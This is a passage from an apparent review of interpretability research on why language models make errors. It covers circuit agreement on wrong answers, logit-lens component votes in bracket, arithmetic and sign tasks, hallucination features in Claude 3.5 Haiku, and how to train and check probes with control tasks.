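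### Agreement on right and wrong answers

Those prompts were designed to cause trouble, whereas Zhang and colleagues looked at errors on ordinary prompts, comparing only the logits of the two names. Correct agreement is the share of the model's right answers that the circuit also gives. Error agreement is the share of the model's errors on which the circuit gives the same wrong answer.

They tested the published circuit and circuits found by three automatic methods. ACDC tests connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output. EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters. Edge Pruning trains a mask that switches connections off. All three methods are designed to match the model's full output probabilities, including those for wrong answers. The table gives agreement in percent. In resample ablation, the replacement activity comes from a single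 other sentence instead of an average.

| Circuit | Size | Correct agreement, mean ablation | Error agreement, mean ablation | Correct agreement, resample ablation | Error agreement, resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 26 heads | 99.5 | 15.2 | 91.2 | 40.6 |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 97.3 | 11.8 | 91.5 | 24.8 |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 99.1 | 41.7 | 97.8 | 51.4 |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 connections | 98.3 | 11.4 | 93.7 | 17.6 |

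Under mean ablation, the circuits therefore matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the right answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of the errors. The poor match on errors barely affects the overall average, because the model made just 884 errors on 100,000 prompts. For the published circuit, overall agreement is 0.99116 × 99.5% + 0.00884 × 15.2%, or about 98.8%. A rule that always picked the right name would agree with the model slightly more often, 99.1% of the time, without explaining anything about the model.

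There are only two possible answers, so a circuit that doesn't reproduce an error must be giving the right name. The published circuit gave the right name on about 750 of the model's 884 errors and reproduced about 134. Random guessing would have reproduced 442, so the circuit is not a noisy copy of the model.

Resample ablation gives higher error agreement for every circuit, but it also makes the circuits wrong more often when the model is right. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) had already shown in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that a circuit's score depends heavily on choices such as the type of ablation. Mean ablation keeps only what the sentences have in common, while resample ablation brings in the names and objects of one particular sentence. The two therefore give the circuit somewhat different tasks.

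A circuit can also fail on prompts that the model gets right. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the prompts on which a version of the name circuit differed most from the model. The model was right in the ten worst cases. For example, it completed "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to" with "Tiffany", while the circuit's top prediction was "them". Many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, so the researchers suspected that components outside the circuit respond to the object being given, whereas the algorithm proposed for the circuit uses only the names.

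### Code, science questions and subtraction

The gap between right and wrong answers varies by task. Zhang and colleagues also tested a four-layer model that completes the documentation of a computer function. The model must choose the function's next argument from 14 candidates, and it was wrong on 3,536 of 10,000 prompts. Matching an error is harder here because there are 13 possible wrong answers.

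Under mean ablation, a published circuit of eight heads matched 77.1% of the model's right answers and 35.8% of its errors. Resample ablation narrowed the gap from 41 points to 8, but mostly because the circuit matched fewer right answers (47.2%). A circuit of 500 connections found by EAP-IG matched 65.6% of right answers and 69.4% of errors, so a circuit can reproduce both about equally well, though this one still missed about a third of each.

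Three larger models answered multiple-choice science questions. Each model had one circuit per question set at each of several sizes. On the harder questions, a circuit with 1% of the connections in Gemma-2 2B reproduced 80.3% of the right answers and 54.4% of the wrong ones.

The Gemma circuit reproduced right answers much better than wrong ones, even though 38.4% of the examples used to find it were errors. This suggests that the gap isn't only due to errors being too rare to influence the search for a circuit. Rarity could still matter for the name circuits, because methods such as EAP-IG average each connection's importance over all the examples. The model made 135 errors in the 13,000 sentences used to find those circuits, so a connection that matters only for errors would appear to have about a hundredth of its real importance.

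When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in an ACDC search on the name task, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. A search with 500 errors and 500 right answers gave 44.2% agreement on errors and 91.4% on right answers.

For subtraction, Llama-3.1 8B had to choose among the whole numbers from 0 to 99. Averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits scored 0.995 on the usual measure of task performance, where the whole model scores 1. But the model made only 56 errors on 1,000 problems. If a circuit reproduced half of them, that 50% would be uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way, so this task can't show much about errors.

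### Close calls

When a model makes an error, the wrong answer often leads by only a small margin. If the lead is 0.1 logits, almost any disturbance will reverse the result, and ablation disturbs the whole network. A circuit might therefore reproduce errors less often than right answers, even if it leaves out nothing specific to errors.

To check this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a right answer that had nearly the same lead, ignoring which answer was ahead. The two leads could differ by at most 0.1 logits. These are some of the results:

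| Circuit | Correct agreement, all | Correct agreement, matched | Error agreement, matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, published, mean ablation | 99.5% | 94.9% | 14.8% |
| Names, EAP-IG, mean ablation | 99.1% | 81.9% | 42.4% |
| Documentation, EAP-IG, mean ablation | 65.6% | 56.7% | 69.4% |
| Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B, 2% of connections | 80.0% | 46.7% | 54.9% |

In the Llama example, close calls account for the whole gap. The circuit was slightly worse at reproducing narrow right answers than at reproducing errors. Gaps of 15 to 21 points remained for Gemma on easier science questions. For the published name circuit, matching made little difference. It preserved nearly all the narrow right answers and lost most of the equally narrow errors, so fragility can't be the main reason. Something in the omitted heads seems to push the model towards the wrong name. (For subtraction, only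 20 of the 56 errors had a suitable partner.)

### Restoring heads to the circuit

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the missing heads. A head can function differently at different positions, so they searched over the 3,574 pairs of a head and a position outside the published circuit, such as "head 3 in layer 0 at the right name". At each step, they used gradients to pick promising pairs, then measured the actual effect of adding them. Their score rewarded error agreement and penalised circuit size and any loss of correct agreement beyond half a percentage point.

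The search added 63 pairs to the original 26. On 26,000 new prompts, the model made 225 errors. The original circuit reproduced 32 of them (14.2%), and the expanded circuit reproduced 169 (75.1%). Agreement on the prompts the model answered correctly fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. The expanded circuit matched the model on 137 more errors but 106 fewer right answers, so overall agreement hardly changed.

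Adding random heads in the same pattern gave error agreement between 17% and 41%, so the choice of heads mattered. The improvement also held when resample ablation replaced mean ablation, with error agreement rising from 40.9% to 60.9% and correct agreement from 91.4% to 97.7%. However, correct agreement fell by 0.85 points on a further 5,200 prompts, more than the 0.5 points the researchers had meant to allow.

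### How a bone changes the name

The researchers traced the 137 errors that only the extended circuit reproduced. One such error occurs on the prompt "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The right answer is "Sara", but the model ranks "Courtney" higher.

An attention head compares a query, computed at its own position, with a key at each earlier position. The better the match, the more information the head takes from that position. The subject-inhibiting heads change the name movers' queries so that they match "Courtney" less well. In the extended circuit, information about the object reaches the inhibiting heads and changes what they take from the second "Courtney". The name movers then attend more to "Courtney" and copy the wrong name.

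To test this account, Zhang and colleagues inserted only the changed part of the inhibition signal into the name movers' queries in the original circuit. This produced the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts.

They also tested the object directly by leaving the prompt unchanged and replacing the information that the added heads took from "bone" with what those heads would have taken from "snack". This restored the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated this with the inhibition signal held fixed, 68 of those repairs disappeared. The object therefore acts largely through inhibition, but the other 39 repairs must have happened some other way. Nobody knows yet which property of a bone matters.

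The second omitted computation starts at the right name. Five heads in the first layer change how the model represents that name, which changes the key that later heads use to find it. In a prompt where the right answer was "Katie" and the model preferred "Vanessa", the ordinary name movers took less information from "Katie" and the negative name movers took more, both of which favour "Vanessa". Copying the changed keys for the right name into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, while changing the keys at other positions reproduced none. The first omitted computation reproduced 120, so at least 18 errors could be produced by either change alone.

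The same name movers produce both "Sara" and "Courtney", depending on the signals that reach them, so these errors don't fit the picture of a separate pathway for each name. Of the three types of error, competition seems closest, since removing the object's influence was usually enough to bring back the right name. But Zhang and colleagues counted a repair whenever the right name moved ahead, even slightly, so the counts don't show how strong the support for it was.

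Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, also found that the object in the prompt affects how often GPT-2 small fails. Their study shows why interventions are needed to explain such an effect. The model failed on 42 of 45 prompts in which someone gave "the keys", but on 19 of 255 with other objects. They let the model write freely and counted anything but the right name as a failure, so these are not the same errors as in Zhang's study.

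Moghadasi and Ghaderi used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activity into many features, each active on few inputs. The feature most strongly linked to failure was labeled "cryptographic keys", which suggested that the model had confused two meanings of the word. But removing the feature did not fix the failures, and accuracy on these prompts went from 6.7% to 4.4%. When they regenerated the prompts with other random seeds, different features were most strongly linked to failure, while the failure rate on "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93%. The feature probably responded to the word "keys" but did not cause the failure by itself.

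### Could the model just favour the repeated name?

Response bias could also explain errors in the name task, if GPT-2 small has a slight general bias toward the subject's name and the added heads restore it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding a constant to the subject's logit in the original circuit, chosen so that the circuit lost as many right answers as the extended one. With the constant added, the original circuit reproduced only 46 of the 225 errors (20.4%), compared with 169 for the extended circuit.

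A constant shift changes the answer wherever the circuit favors the right name by less than the shift. It can reproduce the model's errors only if those are the prompts where the circuit favors the right name by the smallest margins, and mostly they weren't. The tracing results are also evidence against a pure bias. Replacing information about the object shouldn't affect a fixed preference for the repeated name, because both names and the repetition stay the same. But for most of the 137 errors, the wrong answer depended on what else was in the sentence.

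In separate tests on the ACDC circuit, Zhang and colleagues replaced the activity outside the circuit with activity from prompts the model had got wrong. This raised error agreement, as one would expect if the omitted heads behave differently when the model errs. But the same control, simply shifting the output towards the subject's name, reproduced at least as many errors, with about the same loss of right answers. The replacements may have done little more than add a general push towards the subject.

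On the science questions, a correction at the output worked even better. For a circuit from Qwen-2.5 0.5B, the researchers fitted one constant for each answer letter. On 169 held-out questions, error agreement rose from 38.5% to 62.8% and correct agreement from 59.3% to 70.3%. Either the circuit had lost the model's preferences among letters, or the ablation had introduced new ones. Neither involves knowledge of science, so a circuit could match many more of the model's errors here without better explaining how the model reasons about the questions.

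### Does a task's circuit belong to the task?

All these tests compare the model with one circuit per task, but the model may not handle every prompt the same way. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt in the name task. GPT-2 small's circuits fell into groups that depended heavily on the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, another small model, the groups depended more on the wording.

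A circuit found from many prompts can combine such groups without the usual scores showing it. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed this by mixing two tasks, adding numbers and remembering which object is in which box. On a scale where 1 is the whole model's performance, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found from the mixed prompts scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task.

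They then compared circuits from variants of the same task, such as sentences with two people and sentences with three. Each circuit worked well on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. An error could therefore come from a mechanism that the model uses for just a few prompts and that the search missed by averaging across prompts.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, asked whether a task's circuit is particular to that task. They studied five models with up to 4 billion weights on six tasks, including addition, logic, science questions and name completion. For each example, they selected the 10% of components that mattered most, as measured by EAP-IG or relevance patching. The task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of the examples. A circuit is consistent if it contains most of the components selected for each example, and specific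 if disabling it harms its own task more than disabling other tasks' circuits does.

| Components, selection method | Share of each example's selection covered | Extra loss of accuracy from disabling the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and feed-forward blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and feed-forward blocks, relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Single neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
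| Single neurons, relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of whole heads and blocks were therefore consistent but hardly specific. For example, disabling the circuit for science questions harmed a typical other task about as much as disabling that task's own circuit did. In Llama-3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were feed-forward blocks. Circuits of neurons were specific, but those for different examples of the same task shared few neurons.

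The circuits also depended heavily on the method used to find them. On a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), the two methods' circuits of heads and blocks for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Two circuits from the same method can therefore look alike even when the tasks have little in common, so a similar circuit may not show that an error used another task's pathway.

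Unlike with the other neuron circuits, disabling the one for name completion didn't reduce accuracy. A further test on Gemma-2 2B suggests why. Li and Subramani disabled the 256 features that sentences in this task had in common, and the model still got every answer right. When they instead disabled the most important features for each individual sentence, the probability of the right name fell by a factor of at least 160,000. They concluded that the shared features represent the sentence's template, while the features that select the name differ from one sentence to the next.

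That may be why circuits reproduce errors so poorly in this task, since an error depends on which name the model scores higher in a particular sentence. The link is only suggestive, because Li and Subramani used larger models and automatic methods, and the published GPT-2 circuit leaves every feed-forward layer switched on. Their findings about shared blocks therefore don't apply directly to the GPT-2 circuit.

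### What a matching error proves

A circuit that keeps giving the right answer where the model is wrong doesn't fully explain the model's choices, however well it does the task. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat making the same errors as the model as a necessary test for a circuit. But failing the test doesn't show where in the model the missing influence lies, and the ablation may have partly caused the failure, as it did in the sentences with an extra "Mary".

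Passing the test proves less than failing it. A circuit that always chose the repeated name would reproduce every error in the name task but none of the right answers, so matching the model's errors means little unless the circuit also matches its right answers. Even a circuit that matches both well may reach its wrong answers differently from the model. For example, the invented networks A, B and C all call the same cat a dog, but for different reasons. A matching error is more informative when many wrong answers are possible, as in subtraction, than when only one is.

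The 120 errors that followed from changing a single signal are therefore better evidence about the pathway than the rise in error agreement to 75%. The researchers chose the 63 additions because they reproduced errors, and a different set might reproduce them equally well by another route. Testing on new prompts guards against a lucky match but doesn't rule out such an alternative. Changing the inhibition signal, the object and the keys separately tests a specific account of how the wrong name scores higher than the right one, and each change could have had no effect. Still, these interventions explain errors in the circuits. They explain the model only to the extent that the extended circuit works as the model does, and that circuit failed to reproduce 56 of the 225 errors.

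## Component measurements: errors where several mechanisms compete

In the name-completion task, restoring a few dozen omitted components brought back most of the model's errors, so parts of a language model can evidently push towards different answers at once. Each logit is a sum of contributions from the components, so researchers can measure these pushes separately by multiplying the output of one head or neuron by the readout weights, a technique known as the logit lens. A component's vote is the answer whose logit it raises most. Votes cover only direct effects, so a head that works by changing what later heads do, like the subject-inhibiting heads in the name task, may have no meaningful vote.

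### Votes on closing parentheses

Rai and colleagues used votes to study why language models make mistakes when closing nested brackets. The code "print(str(str(454", for example, needs three closing parentheses. All seven models have single tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so the task is a choice among four tokens. The models were almost perfect when the answer was one or two. When it was four, all the GPT-2 models scored 0%, Llama 2 7B 1%, Pythia 83% and CodeLlama 87%.

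CodeLlama averaged 96% accuracy over the four versions of the task, but the output of one of its 1,024 attention heads favored the correct answer almost every time. This head attended mainly to the first function name, whose parenthesis was still open. No other head reached 70% accuracy on all four versions, and 27 heads reached it on only one.

Most components promote wrong tokens along with the right one. For example, one CodeLlama neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by a factor that varies with the input. When tokens are ranked by how much this vector promotes them, ")))" and "))))" are near the top and ")" is near the bottom. When the code needs one parenthesis, the factor is negative (−1.04 on average), which promotes ")". When the code needs four, the factor is positive (1.29 on average), which promotes "))))" but also ")))". A few components reliably promoted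 the right token, but almost none promoted a token only when it was right.

Whether the right token comes out ahead therefore depends on small differences within a large total. Suppose 30 components each add 1.00 to the right token, "))))", and 1.05 to the wrong token, ")))", and one reliable head adds 1.2 to "))))" alone. The wrong token leads by 30 × 0.05 − 1.2 = 0.3. If we multiply the reliable head's output by 1.5, the right token leads by 0.3.

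The repairs that took some models from 0% to about 100% accuracy needed few changes. In GPT-2 XL, amplifying the ten most reliable heads was enough to repair the versions of the task with three and four parentheses. Rai and colleagues amplified the same heads in all four versions, and accuracy on one and two parentheses stayed almost perfect, so the repair did more than push the model towards longer tokens in general.

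A successful repair doesn't show which components caused the errors. In Pythia, two non-overlapping sets of four heads each raised accuracy to about 100%. Amplifying a head that works correctly can also compensate for a fault elsewhere. To show that the unreliable components were responsible, researchers would have to disable them and check whether the model then answered correctly.

The method also failed, for reasons nobody has explained, to fix GPT-2 Small on four parentheses when 60 heads were amplified. GPT-2 Medium, which the method did fix, had the same number of heads that were accurate on that version. The prompts were also very uniform, since only the number in the code changed within each version. The gains were smaller on arithmetic, where Pythia's accuracy on multiplication rose from 14.4% to 34.7% and Llama 3 8B's accuracy on addition rose from 82.3% to 84.3%.

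### Arithmetic as a sum of partial rules

A model can make arithmetic errors even when none of its components is faulty. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models, the largest with 70 billion weights, answer short problems such as "226 − 68 =". These models treat each number up to some limit as a single token, so they must produce the whole answer in one step. In Llama 3 8B, attention heads bring the two numbers and the operator to the final position, and neurons in the later layers then raise the logits of possible answers.

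Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and makes answers in that range more likely. Others respond to properties such as whether the first number is even. The rules determine the answer together, and the right number usually satisfies more of them than any other number does. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

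The following example uses the real rule about 150 to 180 and three invented rules, with invented strengths. The last rule subtracts the leading digits (22 − 6 = 16) without accounting for the borrow.

| Rule | Adds to 148 | Adds to 158 | Adds to 168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Answer ends in 8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Answer is between 140 and 160 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
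| Answer is in the 160s | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Total | 1.9 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Total with the third rule at half strength | 1.45 | 2.45 | 2.6 |

The right answer, 158, normally wins by 0.3. If the third rule responds at only half its usual strength, 168 wins by 0.15. Only one rule is wrong for this problem, and it was just as wrong when the model answered correctly. The answer 168 also has no separate pathway, because most of its support comes from rules that support 158 equally.

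Nikankin and colleagues took the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers and matched 91% of them to a recognisable rule. To test whether these rules mattered, they disabled all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on the problems that rule applied to fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less. The model still often answered correctly because other rules also supported the right answer.

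They then compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had slightly more neurons whose rules should have applied, but those neurons added a little less in total to the logit of the right answer, either because they responded weakly or because they gave that number little support.

That fits the example, but it is weak evidence, because the difference was small and the comparison measured only support for the right answer. A competition error depends on the margin between the right and wrong answers, so we would also need to know how much the same neurons added to the wrong number the model gave. We would expect weak support for the right answer just as much in a wrong-pathway error. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) has the same limitation. It compared heads that several versions of a task share,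 and found that more of them were active, and more strongly, on prompts the model answered correctly.

### Carries and misaligned columns

Errors by models that write out long numbers digit by digit have suggested a different explanation. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates the carry into each column as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the tens digits sum to 14 and the units digits to 11, so the quantity entering the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1.

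An error occurs when noise moves the estimate past a whole number. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the model will almost never misread 1.51, but it will read 0.97 as at least 1 about 27% of the time, which makes the digit one too high. On this account, the model uses the right computation, with no other mechanism competing, but the computation is too imprecise for close cases. The model's internal activity also still contains the correct column sum, but that evidence belongs with the probing experiments.

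Much larger models make similar errors. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave several commercial models from 2024 and 2025 10,000 additions of two numbers with up to 100 digits. They counted an error as a close carry if the first wrong digit was one too high next to a column that summed to 9, or one too low next to a column that summed to 10. They counted it as a misalignment if the answer began with the digits produced by shifting one number sideways before adding. The two types made up 87.9% of errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% by GPT-5 and 92.4% by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

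Misalignment errors reveal a good deal about what went wrong, even without internal measurements. To classify an error as misalignment, Bie and colleagues required at least six matching digits, which a random answer would produce about 0.002% of the time. One particular faulty procedure would give such an answer, as with "ya-ch-t" for "yacht". GPT-5 was also more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, and its tokenizer splits digits into groups of three, so the fault probably involves how the model lines up these groups.

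Errors on close carries are more ambiguous. They appeared largely at random, as if the model had the same chance *p* of failing at each close carry, and so a probability of (1 − *p*)^*n* of getting through *n* of them. Noise in a single estimate would explain this. But partial rules about ranges would also conflict most near a boundary, so competition between them could produce the same off-by-one errors.

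Multiplication errors give some reason to prefer separate rules, at least in small models. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested several small models on 16,991 problems and found that the errors didn't fit the noisy-carry account. When small Qwen models got one of the last digits wrong, the wrong digit usually had the same parity (even or odd) as the right one. Noise that pushed a digit to its neighbour would change its parity. The models seem to keep track of parity more reliably than of the exact digit.

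### Disabling the misleading heads

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, ran the test that the parentheses study lacked. They gave many-step problems, such as tracking the effect of up to 50 actions, to four models of up to about 8 billion weights and examined where the written reasoning first went wrong.

Late in Qwen2.5-7B's network, largely the same heads contributed to right and wrong answers. Six of the ten heads that contributed most to right answers were also among the top ten for wrong answers. When the model erred, two of these heads ranked both the wrong token and the right one among their leading candidates. Earlier in the network, the heads that mattered for right answers were almost entirely different from those that mattered for wrong answers, apart from a few that were necessary for every answer.

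Disabling one of the earlier heads linked to errors could raise the average probability of the right token by about 0.6, much more than one would expect if disabling it had only made the model less certain. The corrected answers also depended on nearly the same heads as answers that were right from the start, with a 93.3% overlap among the top 15. These errors therefore meet the main test for competition between mechanisms.

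Correcting whole solutions was harder. Li and colleagues trained a small model to choose which head to disable whenever the main model was uncertain. Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy over seven tasks rose from 41.7% to 48.5%, and to 61.3% when the researchers supplied the exact location of each error.

### Wrong signs in larger models

In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) extended component measurements to five models with 14 to 72 billion weights. The two tasks were calculating matrix determinants and integrating by parts, a calculus method that repeatedly introduces minus signs. The researchers studied solutions in which a model wrote a plus instead of a minus, or the reverse, and then did the rest of the calculation correctly. One such error led Qwen-2.5-72B to answer 323 instead of 83.

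Within each model, the same few late layers contributed most to the sign whether it was right or wrong. In Qwen, two of these layers pushed towards minus whichever sign the model wrote, and a layer between them pushed back, most strongly when the model wrote a plus. Qwen made errors when nothing opposed the push towards minus strongly enough. A response bias therefore competed with evidence about the particular problem, though the bias came from layers before the readout, not from the output biases. In Llama-3.3-70B, the main layer instead reinforced whichever sign was already ahead.

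The researchers then subtracted the direction in the models' activity that represented "minus". On determinants, this changed 35% of the minus signs at the marked errors in Llama, but it also changed 131 of 138 correct minus signs and none of 72 correct plus signs. The intervention was removing minus signs whether or not they were mistakes. If the researchers had tested only faulty solutions, they might have concluded that they had found the cause of the errors. Subtracting a random direction of the same size had almost no effect, so the usual control for general damage would not have revealed the problem. Anyone claiming to have repaired an error therefore needs to test the same intervention on correct answers of the same kind.

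A failed repair can also mislead, because a repair can fail even when the measurements have located the relevant layers. This happened in Phi-4, the smallest model. The sign also emerged in its late layers, but the intervention changed only 6 of 173 minus signs in faulty determinants. About 15 layers contributed to the sign, and where the model erred, the sign it wrote led by a median of 17.8 logits. Changing a few of those layers couldn't overcome such a lead. The size of the lead also means that these errors, unlike most in the name task, were not close calls.

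### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

Competition between mechanisms can also determine whether a model answers at all. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku invents facts. They trained a more interpretable substitute for part of the model. The substitute's units, called features, often respond to recognisable concepts. The researchers traced how these features influence one another, then tested the most important ones in the original model.

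When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude said it couldn't find a record of him. Features for sports made the names of sports more likely, but "can't answer" features had more influence. These seem to be active by default when Claude is asked a question. With a famous name such as Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and Claude answers "Basketball".

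The interventions mostly supported this account. Activating the known-answer features for Batkin made Claude name an apparently random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing them for Jordan sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical".

Claude made a natural error when Lindsey and colleagues asked it to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the known-name and known-answer features were active, though less than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed those active features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. Recognising the name was apparently enough to switch off the default of declining, even though Claude had no suitable title ready.

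If declining was the right response, this error falls between a wrong-pathway error and a competition error. The computation typical of answerable questions ran and suppressed the one for declining, as in a wrong-pathway error. But the suppression was only partial, and removing it brought the refusal back, as we would expect after a competition error. A readout error seems unlikely, because the balance had already shifted among features inside the model. Claude invented a title, but the refusal experiment can't show whether it had stored a correct one and failed to retrieve it.

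Activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Claude refuse the question about Jordan, and the interventions that worked were often much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues also chose their examples from cases where the method worked, and they say it gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. Their evidence shows how an invented fact can arise, but not how often it arises this way.

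### Old and new information

Researchers can't make these measurements in most commercial models, but they can still check whether the errors suggest competition between mechanisms. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, tested 54 models this way. They gave each model a list that assigned a value to each of 46 categories, such as "visual art: impressionism", and later replaced each value with others, such as "visual art: baroque". They then asked for either the first or the latest value in each category.

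With three values per category, accuracy was about 94% on both questions. With 300, it fell to 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. All 39 models with complete results did better overall on the first value, whereas people in comparable experiments usually have more trouble with old information than with new. Larger models tended to recall the first value better, but size had little relation to how well they recalled the latest.

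The errors also differed somewhat between the two questions. When models got the first value wrong, they most often gave no value (50.8% of errors), whereas when they got the latest value wrong, they most often gave another value from the right category (56.1%). Chattaraj and Raj interpret this as two mechanisms, one in which new information erodes the old and one in which old information actively intrudes. But the difference is modest, since both kinds of error were common on both questions.

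The wrong values also came from opposite ends of the list. With three values per category, their average position was 0.72 when the model should have given the first value and 0.12 when it should have given the latest. Part of this contrast is unavoidable, because a model that misses the first value can only give a later one. If the three positions count as 0, 0.5 and 1, choosing at random between the two wrong values would give averages of 0.75 and 0.25. The 0.72 is therefore no evidence of a bias towards recent values, although the 0.12 may reflect a real bias towards early ones. With longer lists, both averages moved towards 0.5, as they would under random choice.

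Models almost never invented a value (less than 1% of errors) and rarely took one from another category. This supports the narrower conclusion that they usually kept track of which values belonged together but failed to select the right one. We can't tell from the errors whether the latest value was active inside the model but outweighed by an older one, or was never retrieved. Chattaraj and Raj say that behaviour alone can't rule out a single mechanism with two bottlenecks. In an open model, one could disable the heads that attend to the old values and check whether the model then outputs the latest value.

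Behavioural evidence is more specific when researchers vary the suspected competitor, as Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) did with plausibility in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*. They compared plausible nested sentences, such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed", with sentences that had the same grammar but described absurd events. Three models working without extended reasoning did about equally well on both kinds when there were one or two nested clauses. With six, they did over 9 points better on the plausible sentences, as if difficult grammar made them rely more on what usually happens. The two kinds of sentence also contained different words, which could account for some of the gap. But plausibility lowered accuracy on questions about what an action led to, so the absurd sentences can't simply have been harder to read.

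## Probing experiments: the right answer is inside but is not given

When a model gives a wrong answer, a probe can test whether the model's internal activity still contains the right one. If it does, the error may have occurred late in the computation, either in the readout or in a step that failed to use earlier results. But a probe can also detect information that the model never uses, or compute the answer itself.

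### Training and checking a probe

To build a probe for urgent medical messages, researchers run a model on messages that doctors have labelled as urgent or not. They leave the model unchanged and save its activity at one layer as a list of numbers, *h*. The simplest common probe computes a score, *w* · *h* + *b*, and training adjusts only *w* and *b* until urgent messages score higher than the others. The researchers then test the probe on new messages and often report the AUROC, the chance that a random urgent message scores higher than a random non-urgent one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

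A probe with enough adjustable numbers can memorise its task. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this with probes that read each word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, every word in the vocabulary was given a random tag, which a probe could learn only by memorising it. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The difference between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe but only 4.5 for the larger one, so the larger probe's success is much weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes.

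Control tasks can mislead too. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that had looked selective on other tests scored 74.48% on random tags. The activity still identified each word, so a probe could read part of the random task from it. A control also has to account for the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would restore a right answer when patched in. Earlier states restored it more often, so a probe could score well by reading only a state's position. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and the real probes' AUROC was still 0.26 to 0.28 higher than the control's on average.

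Even a selective probe may read information that the model doesn't use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B while the model was told to judge statements wrongly. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activity into features, then ranked the features twice, by alignment with the probe and by influence on the model's answer. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Disabling 16 features that ranked high in both changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for features relevant only to the probe and 1% for random ones.

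### An ambiguous picture or a biased readout

Suppose a probe finds "cat" in a picture that a network called a dog. The picture may have looked almost equally like a cat and a dog, or the readout may have produced "dog" despite clear evidence for "cat". Two more invented networks, D and E, illustrate the difference. Each turns a photograph into two numbers, *h*₁ and *h*₂, and both use the output weights (2, −1) for "cat" and (−1, 2) for "dog".

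Network D has no biases. For one photograph of a cat it computes *h* = (0.50, 0.55), so the logits are:

- cat: 2 × 0.50 − 0.55 = 0.45
- dog: −0.50 + 2 × 0.55 = 0.60

Network E has a bias of 0.9 towards "dog". For its photograph of a cat, *h* = (0.75, 0.50):

- cat: 2 × 0.75 − 0.50 = 1.00
- dog: −0.75 + 2 × 0.50 + 0.90 = 1.15

Both networks answer "dog" with a margin of −0.15 and a probability of 0.54. To tell the errors apart, we need to compare each photograph with photographs of other cats and dogs. Let *d* be *h*₁ − *h*₂, and suppose that in both networks *d* follows a bell curve with an average of 0.4 for cats and −0.4 for dogs, and a standard deviation of 0.3. A new readout trained on equal numbers of other cats and dogs would put the boundary at *d* = 0.

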